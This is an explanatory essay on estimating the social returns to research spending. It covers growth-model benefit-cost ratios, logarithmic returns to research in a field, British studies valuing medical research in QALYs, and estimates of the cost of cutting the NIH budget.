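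They found it difficult to get an average return below $4 per dollar, but they applied these corrections one at a time in their tables. Combining a 20-year delay with the full cost of equipment gives a return of about $2.60 per dollar, if firms buy the equipment only when the ideas are ready to use. That would still be a good investment, though the return is far below the headline figure.

### Would growth stop without research?

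The case for the main assumption comes from standard growth theory. If a country keeps adding machines of the same kind, each one raises output by less than the last, and growth eventually stops unless somebody finds better methods. But these don't always come from research. Jones and Summers mention a Swedish ironworks, Horndal, where productivity kept rising without any apparent investment, presumably because the workers got better at their jobs.

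They partly answer this. Workers in an aircraft factory get faster with practice, but only after engineers have designed the aircraft, so some of this learning is a delayed benefit of research. An idea that comes to someone driving to work may cost nothing, but somebody usually has to pay to develop it. They accept that some growth may be free, and suggest that readers reduce the ratio by the share of growth they think is free.

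Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, made such an adjustment for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He credited research with 40 percent of productivity growth and the rest to factors such as startups, learning on the job and moving workers and money to better uses. That lowers the ratio from 13.3 to 5.3. The 40 percent is a judgement, and nobody has a good way to measure it. But the formula does give a break-even point. At a ratio of 13.3, research covers its cost if it causes 7.5 percent of growth, or about 20 percent with a 20-year delay.

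The assumption is also more reasonable for the world than for one country. If only the United States stopped doing research for a year, American firms could still copy foreign inventions. Jones and Summers therefore repeated the calculation for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, which spent 2.5 percent of income on research and whose income per person grew by 2.2 percent a year. The ratio was 17.6.

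Other omissions make the original figure too low. Official statistics miss some improvements in the quality of goods. If true growth was 0.65 percentage points higher than measured, the ratio is 18.1. National income also leaves out most of the value of living longer, although perhaps a fifth or more of research spending goes to health. Removing a fifth of the cost to exclude health research raises the ratio for the remaining research to 16.7.

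### From the average to the next dollar

Jones and Summers compared a full year of research with none, so all of these ratios are average returns. A finance ministry deciding whether to raise its research budget by 1 percent needs to know the marginal return.

Jones and Summers give two reasons to think the marginal return is high too. First, companies choose projects for their private return and ignore spillovers, so the last project a company accepts may barely pay off for the company yet have spillovers as large as any other project's. Second, funders are bad at predicting success. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' early scores for startups had almost no relation to how well the startups later did. If funders cannot tell good projects from bad, the ones they turn down should be nearly as good as the ones they accept.

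Both arguments are about the quality of the projects waiting for money. They don't rule out that more researchers would duplicate each other's work, or that they would use up the easiest discoveries sooner. For that, Jones and Summers used a model in which the growth rate of productivity depends on the number of researchers $L$ and the level of technology already reached, $A$:

$$\text{growth rate} = \delta \, A^{\theta - 1} L^{\sigma}$$

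The constant $\delta$ only sets the scale. The exponent $\sigma$ (sigma) measures crowding. If it is 1, 10 percent more researchers make 10 percent more progress this year, and if it is 0.5, they make about 5 percent more. The exponent $\theta$ (theta) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help, as calculus and computers did, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made and the remaining ones are harder.

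In this model, the marginal benefit-cost ratio is

$$\frac{\sigma}{1 + (\sigma - \theta)(g/r)} \times \frac{g/r}{x/y}$$

The second part is the average ratio, 13.3. If both exponents equal 1, as early growth models assumed, the first part is 1 and the next dollar is worth as much as the average dollar.

Nobody knows either exponent, but the two must be consistent with past growth. Jones and Summers assumed that the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year, so choosing one exponent determines the other.

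| Effect of past discoveries, $\theta$ | Crowding, $\sigma$ | Marginal benefit-cost ratio | Marginal internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.58 | 11.4 | 101 percent |
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 58 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 6.1 | 30 percent |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 3.7 | 16 percent |

The return is lowest when past discoveries help most, because growth has been steady while the number of researchers rose. If past discoveries helped a great deal and growth still did not speed up, the extra researchers must have been adding very little.

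All of these ratios are well above 1, but the range depends on the 2 percent figure, which Jones and Summers took from the growth of the whole American labour force. If research effort has grown faster than 2 percent without raising the growth rate, crowding or the loss of easy discoveries must be worse than the table allows.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on this. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and measures both for a range of products, industries and firms. For decades, engineers doubled the number of components on a computer chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of 6 or 7 percent a year.

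They found the same pattern in other fields. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, reports that research on crops grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on what counts as crop research. Soybean yields kept growing by about 1 percent a year, and growth in corn yields slowed from around 3 percent.

Davidson used estimates from this work for the American economy between 1930 and 2015, which imply that each time productivity doubles, the next 1 percent improvement takes about five times as much research. In the model above, this means a $\theta$ of −1.4, which he paired with a $\sigma$ of 0.75. With those values, the marginal benefit-cost ratio is 5.6, or 42 percent of the average ratio. If research causes only 40 percent of growth, the marginal ratio falls to about 2.3. The value of $\sigma$ is little better than a guess, since Davidson thought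 anything from 0.4 to 1 could be right.

The marginal return falls partly because research today uses up easy discoveries. If a grant pays for one now, researchers ten years from now have to work on something harder. The grant puts the country ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but that lead shrinks over time. In Davidson's model, most of the benefits of today's research come within 100 years, even though he barely discounts later benefits.

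The evidence on chips and crops does not show that research has become a bad investment. Suppose an economy and its research budget both grow tenfold, and growth stays at 1.8 percent a year. Each dollar of research now adds a tenth as many percentage points of growth, but each point is worth ten times as much money, so the average benefit-cost ratio is unchanged.

An essay published by the OECD points out that how progress is measured also matters. Economists broadly agree that a constant amount of research doesn't produce constant percentage improvements. If a team of breeders adds 2 bushels an acre every year, that is a 2 percent improvement when the yield is 100 bushels and 1 percent when it is 200. By the percentage measure, the team has become half as productive, although it still adds 2 bushels an acre every year.

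Research can return several dollars per dollar and still do less good than a gift to the very poor. Davidson's final estimate is that $110 of additional research does as much good as raising one person's income by 10 percent for a year. Giving the $110 to someone who lives on $500 a year raises their income by 22 percent. This figure for research is for typical research, and according to Open Philanthropy's summary it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three either way. The estimate also leaves out any harm that research does, for example by making a global catastrophe more likely.

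### Why the headline returns differ

Three of the most widely cited estimates of the social return to American research are 55 percent, 67 percent and 140 to 210 percent. They cover different research, and only the 67 percent figure is an average.

| | Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen | Jones and Summers | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social return | 55 percent | 67 percent | 140 to 210 percent |
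| Research covered | Done by companies | All research | Civilian, paid for by the federal government |
| Comparison | A little more research with a little less | All research with none | Larger budgets with smaller ones |
| How long the benefit lasts | It fades | Forever | It fades by 16 percent a year |
| Benefits per dollar at a 5 percent discount rate | 2.6 | 13.3 | 6.7 to 10.0 |

(The 2.6 assumes that the benefits of company research also fade by 16 percent a year. None of the figures in the last row allows for a delay.)

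Fieldhouse and Mertens argue that the three estimates are roughly consistent, because a high return on civilian government research and a low one on defence research can average out to about 67 percent. Clancy (2025) sets out the arithmetic in *May 2025 Updates*. Since the war, companies have funded about 54 percent of American research, while defence research has made up 26 percent and civilian government research 20 percent. With returns of 55 percent on company research, 25 percent on defence research and 175 percent on civilian government research, the weighted average is 71 percent.

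This support is weaker than it looks. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not tell from their data whether defence research helps productivity at all, so they reached the 25 percent for defence by assuming that weapons development has no spillovers and that the 14 percent of defence research money that goes to basic and applied research pays off as well as civilian research does. They also calculated what the return on defence research would have to be for the average to come out at exactly 67 percent. The answer was about 10 percent with their preferred estimate for civilian research, and anywhere from −22 to 34 percent across their range of estimates. When the defence return can vary this much, it is not hard to make the other returns fit together.

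The sum also treats a permanent benefit the same as one that fades. Jones and Summers assume that a discovery raises productivity permanently, because later discoveries build on it even when they replace it. In the other two studies, the benefit of each year's research fades. At a 5 percent discount rate, 71 cents a year that fades by 16 percent annually is worth $3.40, while 67 cents a year forever is worth $13.30. So two almost identical rates of return imply benefits that differ by a factor of four. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that these are rough calculations and that the three methods are not strictly comparable.

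Clancy adds a comparison with Dyèvre's work on individual firms. If research causes all growth, then 1 percent more research for one year should raise productivity by 0.018 percent. In Dyèvre's results, an increase in government research of the same size in dollars raises productivity by 0.053 percent after five years. This suggests that government research is worth more than average if the extra spending lasted one year. If it lasted all five, the expected gain from average research is 0.09 percent, and government research looks worse than average.

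For a government setting a civilian research budget, the estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens is the most relevant, because they studied what happened when such budgets changed. But it covers large changes across whole agencies, so it is little help in estimating the return on another million dollars for a particular field, which is often what a funder wants to know.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

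There is rarely enough data to estimate the marginal return on research in a single field. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed a way to estimate it for problems where nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution will take, such as building an economically viable fusion power plant.

Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty, meaning the total spending at which somebody solves it. A funder thinks the difficulty is between $1 million and $1 billion but does not know even the order of magnitude. The funder should then think it about equally likely that the problem costs $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, or $100 million to $1 billion, which gives each range a one-third chance. It would be strange to treat every dollar amount as equally likely instead, since that would put a 90 percent chance on the solution costing more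 than $100 million.

In general, if the difficulty lies between $a$ and $b$ and is spread evenly on this kind of scale, the chance of having solved the problem after spending $z$ is

$$P(z) = \frac{\ln(z/a)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

Every doubling of total spending adds the same amount to this chance, so Cotton-Barratt calls the returns logarithmic. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is the slope of the curve:

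$$\frac{dP}{dz} = \frac{k}{z}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\ln(b/a)}$$

The next dollar's value is therefore inversely proportional to what everyone has spent so far. In the example, another $1 million adds 1.4 percentage points when total spending is $10 million and 0.14 points when it is $100 million.

These are the chances before work begins. If the field has spent $100 million and failed, the funder can rule out the two lower ranges, and the chance of success from the next million rises from 0.14 percentage points to 0.43, still much lower than the 2.2 points after $10 million of failure. Past about $370 million of failure, the chance rises with each extra million, but only because the formula assumes that $1 billion is certain to be enough. A funder who thinks the problem might be impossible should ignore that part of the curve.

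With logarithmic returns, the average and marginal returns can differ greatly. Suppose each doubling of spending on a disease adds one percentage point to the chance of a cure. Going from $1 million to $100 million takes 6.6 doublings and adds 6.6 points, an average of 0.067 points per million. The next million adds only 0.014 points. A charity that told donors the average would overstate the effect of their money almost fivefold, even if its data were accurate.

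### From one problem to a whole field

Cotton-Barratt then extended the argument to fields with many problems. A field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. If researchers solve the easiest first, the first group costs $10 million in total, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion. Each group brings the same benefit as the one before for ten times the money. The field's actual benefits, and not only the benefits a funder should expect, therefore grow with the logarithm of spending. Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns, a name that the philosopher Rescher (1997) had also used as a title.

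Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which they split their money equally among all the unsolved problems. He used 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. When total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of about 4, close to the 5 that the law predicts. From 1,000 to 2,000 units it fell by a factor of only 1.4, where the law predicts 2, because by then researchers had solved most of the problems and were concentrating on the few that remained. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9 over the same range. The law therefore works best in the middle of a field's life.

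### How well does the curve fit?

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared the prediction with figures on drug approvals, quality of life, past research progress and experience curves (the fall in a product's cost as firms make more of it), and concluded that the figures support it. The evidence on computer chips also fits the prediction. If research effort grows exponentially while chip density doubles at a steady rate, each doubling of effort produces the same number of doublings in density.

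However, this depends on counting progress in doublings. If we count the components on a chip instead, each doubling of research effort added far more of them than the last. Data alone cannot determine which count is right, because that depends on what the components are worth to users. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a cure or a proof, because the benefit comes all at once, but that also leaves no series of results to test.

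Evidence from corn yields and drug research suggests that returns sometimes fall faster than the law predicts. Growth in corn yields slowed even though crop research grew rapidly. According to J.W. Scannell, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The law can explain this only if total past spending also grew about a hundredfold. Approvals per dollar have recovered slightly since 2010, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases, so each new drug helps fewer patients.

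None of these comparisons is a strong test. Research spending, technology and wealth all rose together over the same decades, and a curve that flattens a little faster or slower than a logarithm would often fit about as well. A post on a forum about effective charity, *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, treats logarithmic returns as one case in a family of curves and leaves open which distribution of opportunities is realistic. Doubling the field's budget halves the value of the next dollar if returns are logarithmic, but cuts it by only 29 percent if that value is inversely proportional to the square root of total spending.

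### When the next dollar is worth more, or nothing

Some problems have a large start-up cost. If a project needs a $50 million machine before anyone can run the first experiment, the first $49 million achieves nothing and the next few million may achieve a great deal. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with an unpredictable part and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units. Nobody can finish it with less than 1,000, so the returns are not logarithmic near that point. Returns can also depart from the logarithmic pattern near 100,000 units, if researchers know a slow method that is sure to work with that amount and are looking for a faster one.

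Other problems need a minimum scale because they require several discoveries in a limited time. The blog post *Additive, multiplicative, and exponential economics* models a project that needs ten discoveries within ten years. Suppose each scientist makes one useful discovery per decade on average, at random times.

| Scientists | Chance of ten discoveries in ten years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 percent |
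| 10 | 54 percent |
| 15 | 93 percent |
| 20 | 99.5 percent |

The first five scientists add 3 percentage points to the chance of success, and the next five add 51. A funder who assumed logarithmic returns would expect the first five to be the best value, and might spread the money over several projects that are all too small to succeed. Once a project has 15 scientists, adding more raises its chance of success very little.

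In a crowded field, returns can fall faster than the logarithmic curve predicts. Several laboratories may be pursuing the same result, in which case an extra grant only affects which of them finds it first. If there are few trained people, more money may mostly raise their pay. Jones and Summers doubt that this is a serious limit for American research as a whole, because the country could admit more foreign scientists and introduce more children to careers in research. But these remedies take years, which is too slow to help a small field whose budget doubles in twelve months.

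At the other extreme are problems where each extra dollar achieves as much as the one before. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on a similar forum, gives the example of paying people to haul away rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Some research is like this, such as testing a long list of chemicals one by one with the same equipment.

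Deadlines are another problem for the logarithmic curve, which depends on total spending but not on when the money arrives. A vaccine that arrives after an epidemic has ended prevents no infections, even if the curve made the spending look worthwhile. Late funding may also fail to speed up the research if each experiment has to wait for the results of the last. A funder with a deadline therefore needs to estimate how much of the remaining work researchers can do in parallel, as well as how much the field has already spent.

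## What medical research returns, counted in years of healthy life

National income leaves out most of the value of living longer, so economists who study medical research usually put a price on the years of life or quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it adds. Top-down studies value the whole improvement in a country's health and credit research with a share of it. Bottom-up studies add up the gains from particular treatments. Top-down studies tend to report much larger returns, partly because they put a higher price on a year of life and leave out costs that bottom-up studies include.

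### Crediting research with a share of longer lives

*Exceptional Returns* (2000), a report by the American campaign Funding First, valued the fall in deaths from heart disease and stroke between 1970 and 1990 at $1.5 trillion a year. It credited a third of this, $500 billion a year, to medical research, according to *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* (Glover, Montague and colleagues, 2018).

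The figures are huge because many people gain and each year of life is assigned a high dollar value. If 340 million Americans each lived one year longer, and a year of life is worth $100,000, the total gain would be $34 trillion, about what the American economy produces in a year. The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, who wrote a background paper for Funding First, later estimated that cutting American cancer deaths by 1 percent would be worth $500 billion. William Nordhaus found that the increase in Americans' lifespans over the twentieth century was worth about as much to them as the growth in everything else they consumed.

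These figures measure the value of better health, whatever caused it. The NIH spends about $48 billion a year, or $1.2 trillion over 25 years. If research caused 3.5 percent of that $34 trillion gain, it would repay 25 years of NIH budgets, before discounting, and if it caused half, it would repay them 14 times over. The return depends almost entirely on the share of the gain that research caused. People also live longer because they smoke less, earn more and see doctors more often.

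Australian consultants reused the method and title for their own *Exceptional Returns* reports. They assumed that research caused 50 percent of the improvement in healthy lifespan, and acknowledged having no evidence for this figure. The first report, in 2003, also ignored the delay between research and better health, while later ones projected health gains 40 years ahead. The 2011 report gave a benefit-cost ratio of 2.7 for cancer research. With the same method, the ratio would fall below 1 if research caused less than about 19 percent of the improvement.

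Some economists have tried to estimate the share. Frank Lichtenberg compared the number of new cancer drugs with changes in survival, and concluded that the drugs accounted for 50 to 60 percent of the improvement in American cancer survival rates after 1971. But doctors measure survival from the date of diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier can raise the survival rate even if the patient lives no longer. Cutler and others credited medical advances with at least half of the gain in American life expectancy since 1950. According to a note in *Medical Research: What's it worth?* (2008), they studied health care spending and did not estimate how much of the gain came from research.

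### Adding up treatments one by one

*Medical Research: What's it worth?* was the first in a series of bottom-up studies in Britain. Researchers at Brunel University, the Office of Health Economics and RAND Europe wrote it for the Medical Research Council (MRC) and other funders. It covered heart disease and mental health. Later studies covered cancer and musculoskeletal disease, which includes arthritis, back pain and weak bones.

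The musculoskeletal study shows how the method works. Glover and colleagues first estimated that the British government and charities spent £1.4 billion on this research between 1978 and 1997, in 2013 prices. For funders that had never recorded their spending by disease, they assumed that musculoskeletal research made up 3 percent of all health research.

They then listed the main treatments that had improved or come into use between 1994 and 2013. For each, they multiplied the number of new patients by the QALYs each patient gained compared with the older treatment. The total was 871,693 QALYs. They valued each QALY at £25,000, the middle of the range the National Health Service (NHS) then normally used to judge new treatments, for a total of £21.8 billion. Delivering the treatments cost the NHS £5.8 billion, leaving a net benefit of £16 billion.

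Subtracting the cost of care has a large effect on which research looks valuable. New biological drugs for rheumatoid arthritis helped many patients, but drug companies had mostly set prices near the most the NHS would pay, so the newer arthritis drugs as a whole had a negative net benefit. By contrast, the average hospital stay after a hip replacement fell from 12.7 days in 1999 to 5.7 days in 2013, which saved a great deal of money. The return on research that leads to a patented drug may therefore rise years later, when the patent expires and the price falls. (The economists left company research out of the costs because the NHS already pays for it through drug prices.)

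British research produced only part of these benefits. To estimate its share, the economists looked at the papers cited in British clinical guidelines and found that 30 percent had at least one author in Britain. They therefore credited British research with £4.8 billion of the net benefit, or about £3.43 for each £1 spent.

The last step was to estimate the delay between funding and better health. The cited papers were on average nine years old when the guidelines appeared. The economists added three years between funding and publication and four between a recommendation and its effect on health, for a total of 16 years. The internal rate of return was 6.8 percent.

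The next table compares the three diseases that the economists studied in most detail, with money in 2013 prices.

| | Heart disease | Cancer | Musculoskeletal disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on research | £133 million | £290 million | £70 million |
| Yearly net benefit of the treatments | £3,559 million | £6,458 million | £801 million |
| Share credited to British research | 17 percent | 17 percent | 30 percent |
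| Benefit credited per £1 of research | £4.55 | £3.79 | £3.43 |
| Delay | 17 years | 15 years | 16 years |
| Internal rate of return | 9 percent | 10 percent | 7 percent |

The last row can be roughly calculated from the two above it. For heart disease, £1 has to grow by 9.3 percent a year to reach £4.55 in 17 years. The same calculation gives 8 percent for musculoskeletal research, but the actual figure is lower because most of the benefits came late in the period. Patients gained about 4,500 QALYs in 1994 and 108,000 in 2013.

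### How firm are the 7, 9 and 10 percent?

Glover and colleagues recalculated the musculoskeletal return with other assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6.8 percent |
| A QALY is worth £13,000 | 0.8 percent |
| A QALY is worth £20,000 | 5.0 percent |
| A QALY is worth £60,000 | 12.9 percent |
| British research gets credit for 20 percent | 4.5 percent |
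| The delay is 11 years | 8.1 percent |
| The delay is 20 years | 5.5 percent |
| Net benefits are 25 percent lower | 5.1 percent |
| Shorter hospital stays do not count | 5.5 percent |

The value placed on a QALY matters so much because the cost of care stays the same. Care costs about £6,600 for each QALY gained, so the net benefit is £18,400 if a QALY is valued at £25,000, but only £6,400 if it is valued at £13,000.

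Several of these assumptions could be wrong at once. If a QALY is valued at £20,000, the share is 20 percent and the delay is 20 years, the return is a little over 2 percent, which is below the British government's discount rate.

The 30 percent share credited to British research has the weakest evidence behind it. Britain produces only about 7 to 9 percent of the world's medical research papers, and people who write British guidelines may prefer local studies. Counting each British author's contribution separately lowers the share to 25 percent.

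We also cannot infer from a share of citations what would have happened without the British research. Another way to judge the £4.8 billion is to ask how much longer patients would have waited for the same treatments. Most of the benefits came in the last few years, so a two-year delay to every treatment would have reduced the benefits up to 2013 by £3.7 billion, and a three-year delay by £5.5 billion. The 30 percent share is therefore roughly equivalent to assuming that British research brought these treatments forward by two and a half years. That seems plausible for some treatments, but companies sell new drugs worldwide, so the NHS might have got those almost as soon without British research.

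Glover, Buxton and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, estimated a net benefit of £124 billion from 5.9 million QALYs, but £80 billion of it came from people smoking less. Excluding the gains from reduced smoking, the return falls from 10.1 percent to 2.4 percent.

As Glover and colleagues say, leaving out smoking entirely is too strict, because research showed that smoking causes lung cancer and later that it harms bystanders. But taxes, laws and changing habits also reduced smoking. Crediting research with the whole benefit relies on the same kind of guess about research's share that makes the top-down studies unreliable. The estimate also omits the costs of anti-smoking measures outside the NHS, though it omits the other diseases those measures prevented as well.

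The economists studied musculoskeletal disease next, partly because smoking has little effect on it. They found a return of 7 percent, which is better evidence than the cancer study gave that medical research can be worth its cost without a large fall in smoking.

All three returns are averages across a field's research. Public and charitable spending on cancer research roughly doubled in the 2000s, and Glover and colleagues note that benefits would have to rise in proportion to keep the return at 10 percent. They counted only health gains in Britain.

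### How 9 percent became 39 percent

The 2008 study became famous for larger total returns, which the MRC's *Economic Impact Reporting Framework* for 2008/09 lists as 39 percent for heart research and 37 percent for mental health research. Only 9 and 7 percentage points of these came from better health. The other 30 points in each total were an estimate of the effect on national income.

That estimate had two parts. First, public research encourages companies to do more research of their own. The evidence came from two American studies of NIH spending. Toole's implied that 1 percent more public research leads to about 1 percent more company research, and Ward and Dranove's implied 2.5 percent more. Second, company research benefits the rest of the economy. The 2008 study reviewed 11 papers and put this social return at about 50 percent a year. Combining the two parts gave an estimate of 26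 to 34 percent.

Little of this evidence was about British medicine. According to Glover and colleagues, much of it dated from the 1960s and 1970s or came from farm research. So three quarters of a well-known figure for British heart research depended on evidence from other countries and, to some extent, other industries.

Sussex, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research*, re-estimated the effect on national income using British figures instead of American ones. They compared public and company research spending on ten groups of diseases between 1982 and 2012, and found that 1 percent more public spending was associated with 0.81 percent more company spending. Each extra £1 of public spending was associated with between 83p and £1.07 of extra company spending. The British figures lowered the estimated effect on national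 income from 30 percent to between 15 and 18 percent, and the total return to between 24 and 28 percent.

The British data are more relevant, but the link between public and company research spending may not be causal. Companies do not report their research spending by disease, so Sussex and colleagues estimated it from the papers their scientists published. Their tests suggested that public and company spending each help to predict the other. They also estimated that 44 percent of the companies' response comes within a year, which is very fast if companies are waiting for discoveries to build on. Joint projects, or a new idea that excites both kinds of funder, could better explain such a quick response. Sussex and colleagues describe their result as an association, and they did not re-examine the 50 percent social return.

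Like public research, company research uses up scientists and money, so it is a cost, and only what it produces is a benefit. Advocates sometimes count the extra company research as the benefit. For example, ACT for NIH's *Fast Facts* (2025), a leaflet from an American campaign, lists $8.38 of industry research for each extra dollar of public basic research.

The two returns also cannot simply be added together. Sussex and colleagues explain a return of 17 percent as equivalent to receiving 17p a year forever for each £1. The 30 percent in the earlier study would then mean 30p a year forever. A 9 percent return over 17 years means a single benefit of £4.33 in year 17. The internal rate of return on both together is the $r$ that solves

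$$1 = \frac{0.30}{r} + \frac{4.33}{(1+r)^{17}}$$

The total return is about 31 percent, not 39, because a health benefit 17 years away counts for almost nothing at such a high discount rate. With 17p a year in place of 30p, the total is about 21 percent, not 26.

Health gains make up more of the total benefit when measured in present values. At a 3 percent discount rate, they are worth about £2.60 per £1 of research, while the effect on national income, 17p a year forever, is worth £5.70. About two thirds of the total still depends on the income effect, which is less certain, so the health gains alone are a safer basis for judging the research. In *Bang for your buck*, Grant, Montague and colleagues sum up the series as a return of 25p a year for every pound spent.

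### What a QALY from research costs

A health service can also compare research with treatments directly by calculating the research cost per QALY. Crediting British musculoskeletal research with 30 percent of 871,693 QALYs, or about 262,000, gives a cost of about £5,400 per QALY. Adding 16 years of interest at 3 percent raises this to £8,600. Neither figure includes what the NHS spent on the treatments themselves.

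| | Research, with interest | Care | Total cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musculoskeletal research | £8,600 | £6,600 | £15,200 |
| Cancer research | £8,300 | £4,000 | £12,300 |
| Cancer research, leaving out smoking | £16,900 | £9,800 | £26,700 |

Some published figures are much lower. ACS CAN's *We can't afford to lose momentum* (2025), a leaflet from an American cancer charity's campaigning arm, credits publicly supported cancer trials with 14.2 million years of life at $326 each. That implies a total cost of $4.6 billion, about a tenth of one year's NIH budget, which can hardly include the cost of the laboratory research behind the treatments or of giving them to patients. The $326 may be a fair estimate for the trials alone, since testing a treatment often costs little compared with inventing it.

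We can judge whether £15,200 is good value by comparing it with what the NHS pays for new medicines. Until this year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to pay for, normally accepted new medicines that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In April, NICE (2026) raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 after a government decision. For very rare diseases, it can accept £100,000 to £300,000. By the normal standard, both musculoskeletal and cancer research were good value, though cancer research was only borderline without the gains from reduced smoking.

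But the NHS has a fixed budget, so paying for one treatment means giving up another. Glover and colleagues use an estimate that the NHS could gain a QALY elsewhere for £13,000. If the NHS spends £35 million on a new drug that costs £35,000 per QALY, patients who take the drug gain 1,000 QALYs, but other patients lose the roughly 2,700 that the same money would have bought them.

Willingness to pay is how much other spending people would give up for an extra year of healthy life. Glover and colleagues use £60,000. Both figures can be right. If people value a QALY at £60,000 and the NHS can produce one for £13,000, people would probably be better off with a larger health budget. Until the budget grows, a drug that costs £35,000 per QALY still does more harm than good to patients as a group.

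The right figure for research depends on where the money comes from. If a government takes it from the health budget, £13,000 applies. By that measure, musculoskeletal research did slightly less good than the same money would have done in hospitals and clinics, and cancer research did about as much. If the money comes from higher taxes or other departments, a figure closer to £60,000 applies to the research spending, although the cost of the resulting care still displaces other treatments. Glover and colleagues argued for a figure based on what the health service gives up, but they used NICE's threshold of £25,000, nearly double the £13,000.

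A higher threshold also doesn't mean that health has become more valuable. The government agreed to the new range alongside a trade deal with the United States (*NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, The Pharmaceutical Journal). NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result. If economists now valued a QALY at £30,000, the middle of the new range, the return on musculoskeletal research would rise from 6.8 to 8.1 percent even though the research had not changed.

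### What would cutting American medical research cost?

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by 43 percent, or $20 billion a year. Cutler and Glaeser (2025), in *Cutting the NIH*, estimated that over 25 years the cut would save $500 billion, but Americans would lose health worth $8.2 trillion.

They assumed that the NIH could absorb part of the cut through greater efficiency, so that effective research funding would fall by 33 percent. From the study of NIH grants and patents by Azoulay and colleagues, they calculated that this would reduce drug patents by 15.3 percent, and assumed 15.3 percent fewer new treatments. American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015, and another study credited 48 percent of this to new medical treatments. The loss per person is therefore

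$$0.153 \times 0.48 \times 3.3 = 0.24 \text{ years}$$

For 340 million people, that comes to 82 million years of life, which they valued at $100,000 each.

This estimate is top-down, but it is better than the one in *Exceptional Returns* because Cutler and Glaeser had evidence for both shares and estimated the effect of changing the budget rather than the effect of all past research. But they did not discount the benefits, subtract the cost of care or allow for a delay. The table applies the British studies' approach to their figures, adding one change at a time.

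| Change, added to those above it | Health lost per dollar saved |
|---|---|
| As published | $16 |
| Value a year of life at £25,000, or about $33,000 | $5.40 |
| Subtract care at £6,600, or about $8,800, per year of life | $4.00 |
| Discount the health gains at 3 percent for 17 years | $2.40 |

At the same 3 percent discount rate, the British studies imply a benefit of roughly £2 to £3 per £1 of research. Most of the gap between $16 and the British results therefore comes from the price put on a year of life and from costs and delays that Cutler and Glaeser left out. The close match is partly luck, because American care costs more than British care, and Americans are richer and may well value a year of life more highly.

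The weakest step is from patents to years of life. Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect of fairly small differences in funding, and Cutler and Glaeser applied it to a cut of a third. Patents also vary greatly in value, so the NIH would lose less than 15.3 percent of the health gains if it could identify and cancel the least promising grants. With the $2.40 figure, the cut would save more than it cost if those gains fell by less than about 6 percent. However, the administration was also cancelling grants for reasons unrelated to their promise, which makes such careful selection unlikely.

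According to ACT for NIH, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a permanent 10 percent cut in NIH funding for external preclinical research would reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5 percent, or two a year. Cutler and Glaeser assumed almost exactly the same proportional effect. The CBO estimate supports their assumption only modestly, because both may draw on the same research.

The Center for Research on the Wisconsin Economy (2025) used the market value of patents instead. It estimated that each $10 million of NIH grants leads to 2.7 company patents worth $20 million to $30 million, and that a 40 percent budget cut would lose well over $28 billion to $42 billion of social benefit. A patent's market value is its worth to a company, so these figures are closer to a private return and leave out most of what patients gain.

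These forecasts cannot be tested, because Congress did not make the cut. Think Global Health's *Lenacapavir the HIV breakthrough proving why NIH funding matters* reports that committees in both chambers backed a budget of about $48 billion for 2026, slightly more than the year before, and that the president signed the final spending law on 3 February.

During the debate, campaigners often used a different figure, the economic activity generated by NIH funding, which United for Medical Research's *A Proven, Reliable Investment* (2026) puts at $2.57 for every dollar. This activity includes the wages of laboratory staff and what they spend in local shops. Building roads or cutting taxes would also have produced such activity, and the figure would be the same if none of the research had ever helped a patient.

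## Value-of-information analysis for choosing research in advance

The British studies in the previous section valued medical research after doctors had begun to use the results. A funder deciding whether to pay for a new trial has no results yet, but can ask what the trial might find and what doctors would do differently in each case. Value-of-information analysis uses the answers to estimate what the trial is worth in money. Its main principle is that research is worth something to a decision-maker only if it could change a decision, so a trial is worth nothing to a health service that would keep using the same drug whatever the trial showed.

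### Working out what a trial is worth

Suppose a health service is deciding whether to adopt a new treatment. The treatment has a 60 percent chance of being better than the existing one, with a net benefit of £1,000 per patient (the value of the extra health minus the extra cost), and a 40 percent chance of being worse, with a net loss of £1,000 per patient. On average, adopting it gains £200 per patient (£600 minus £400), so without further evidence the service should adopt it.

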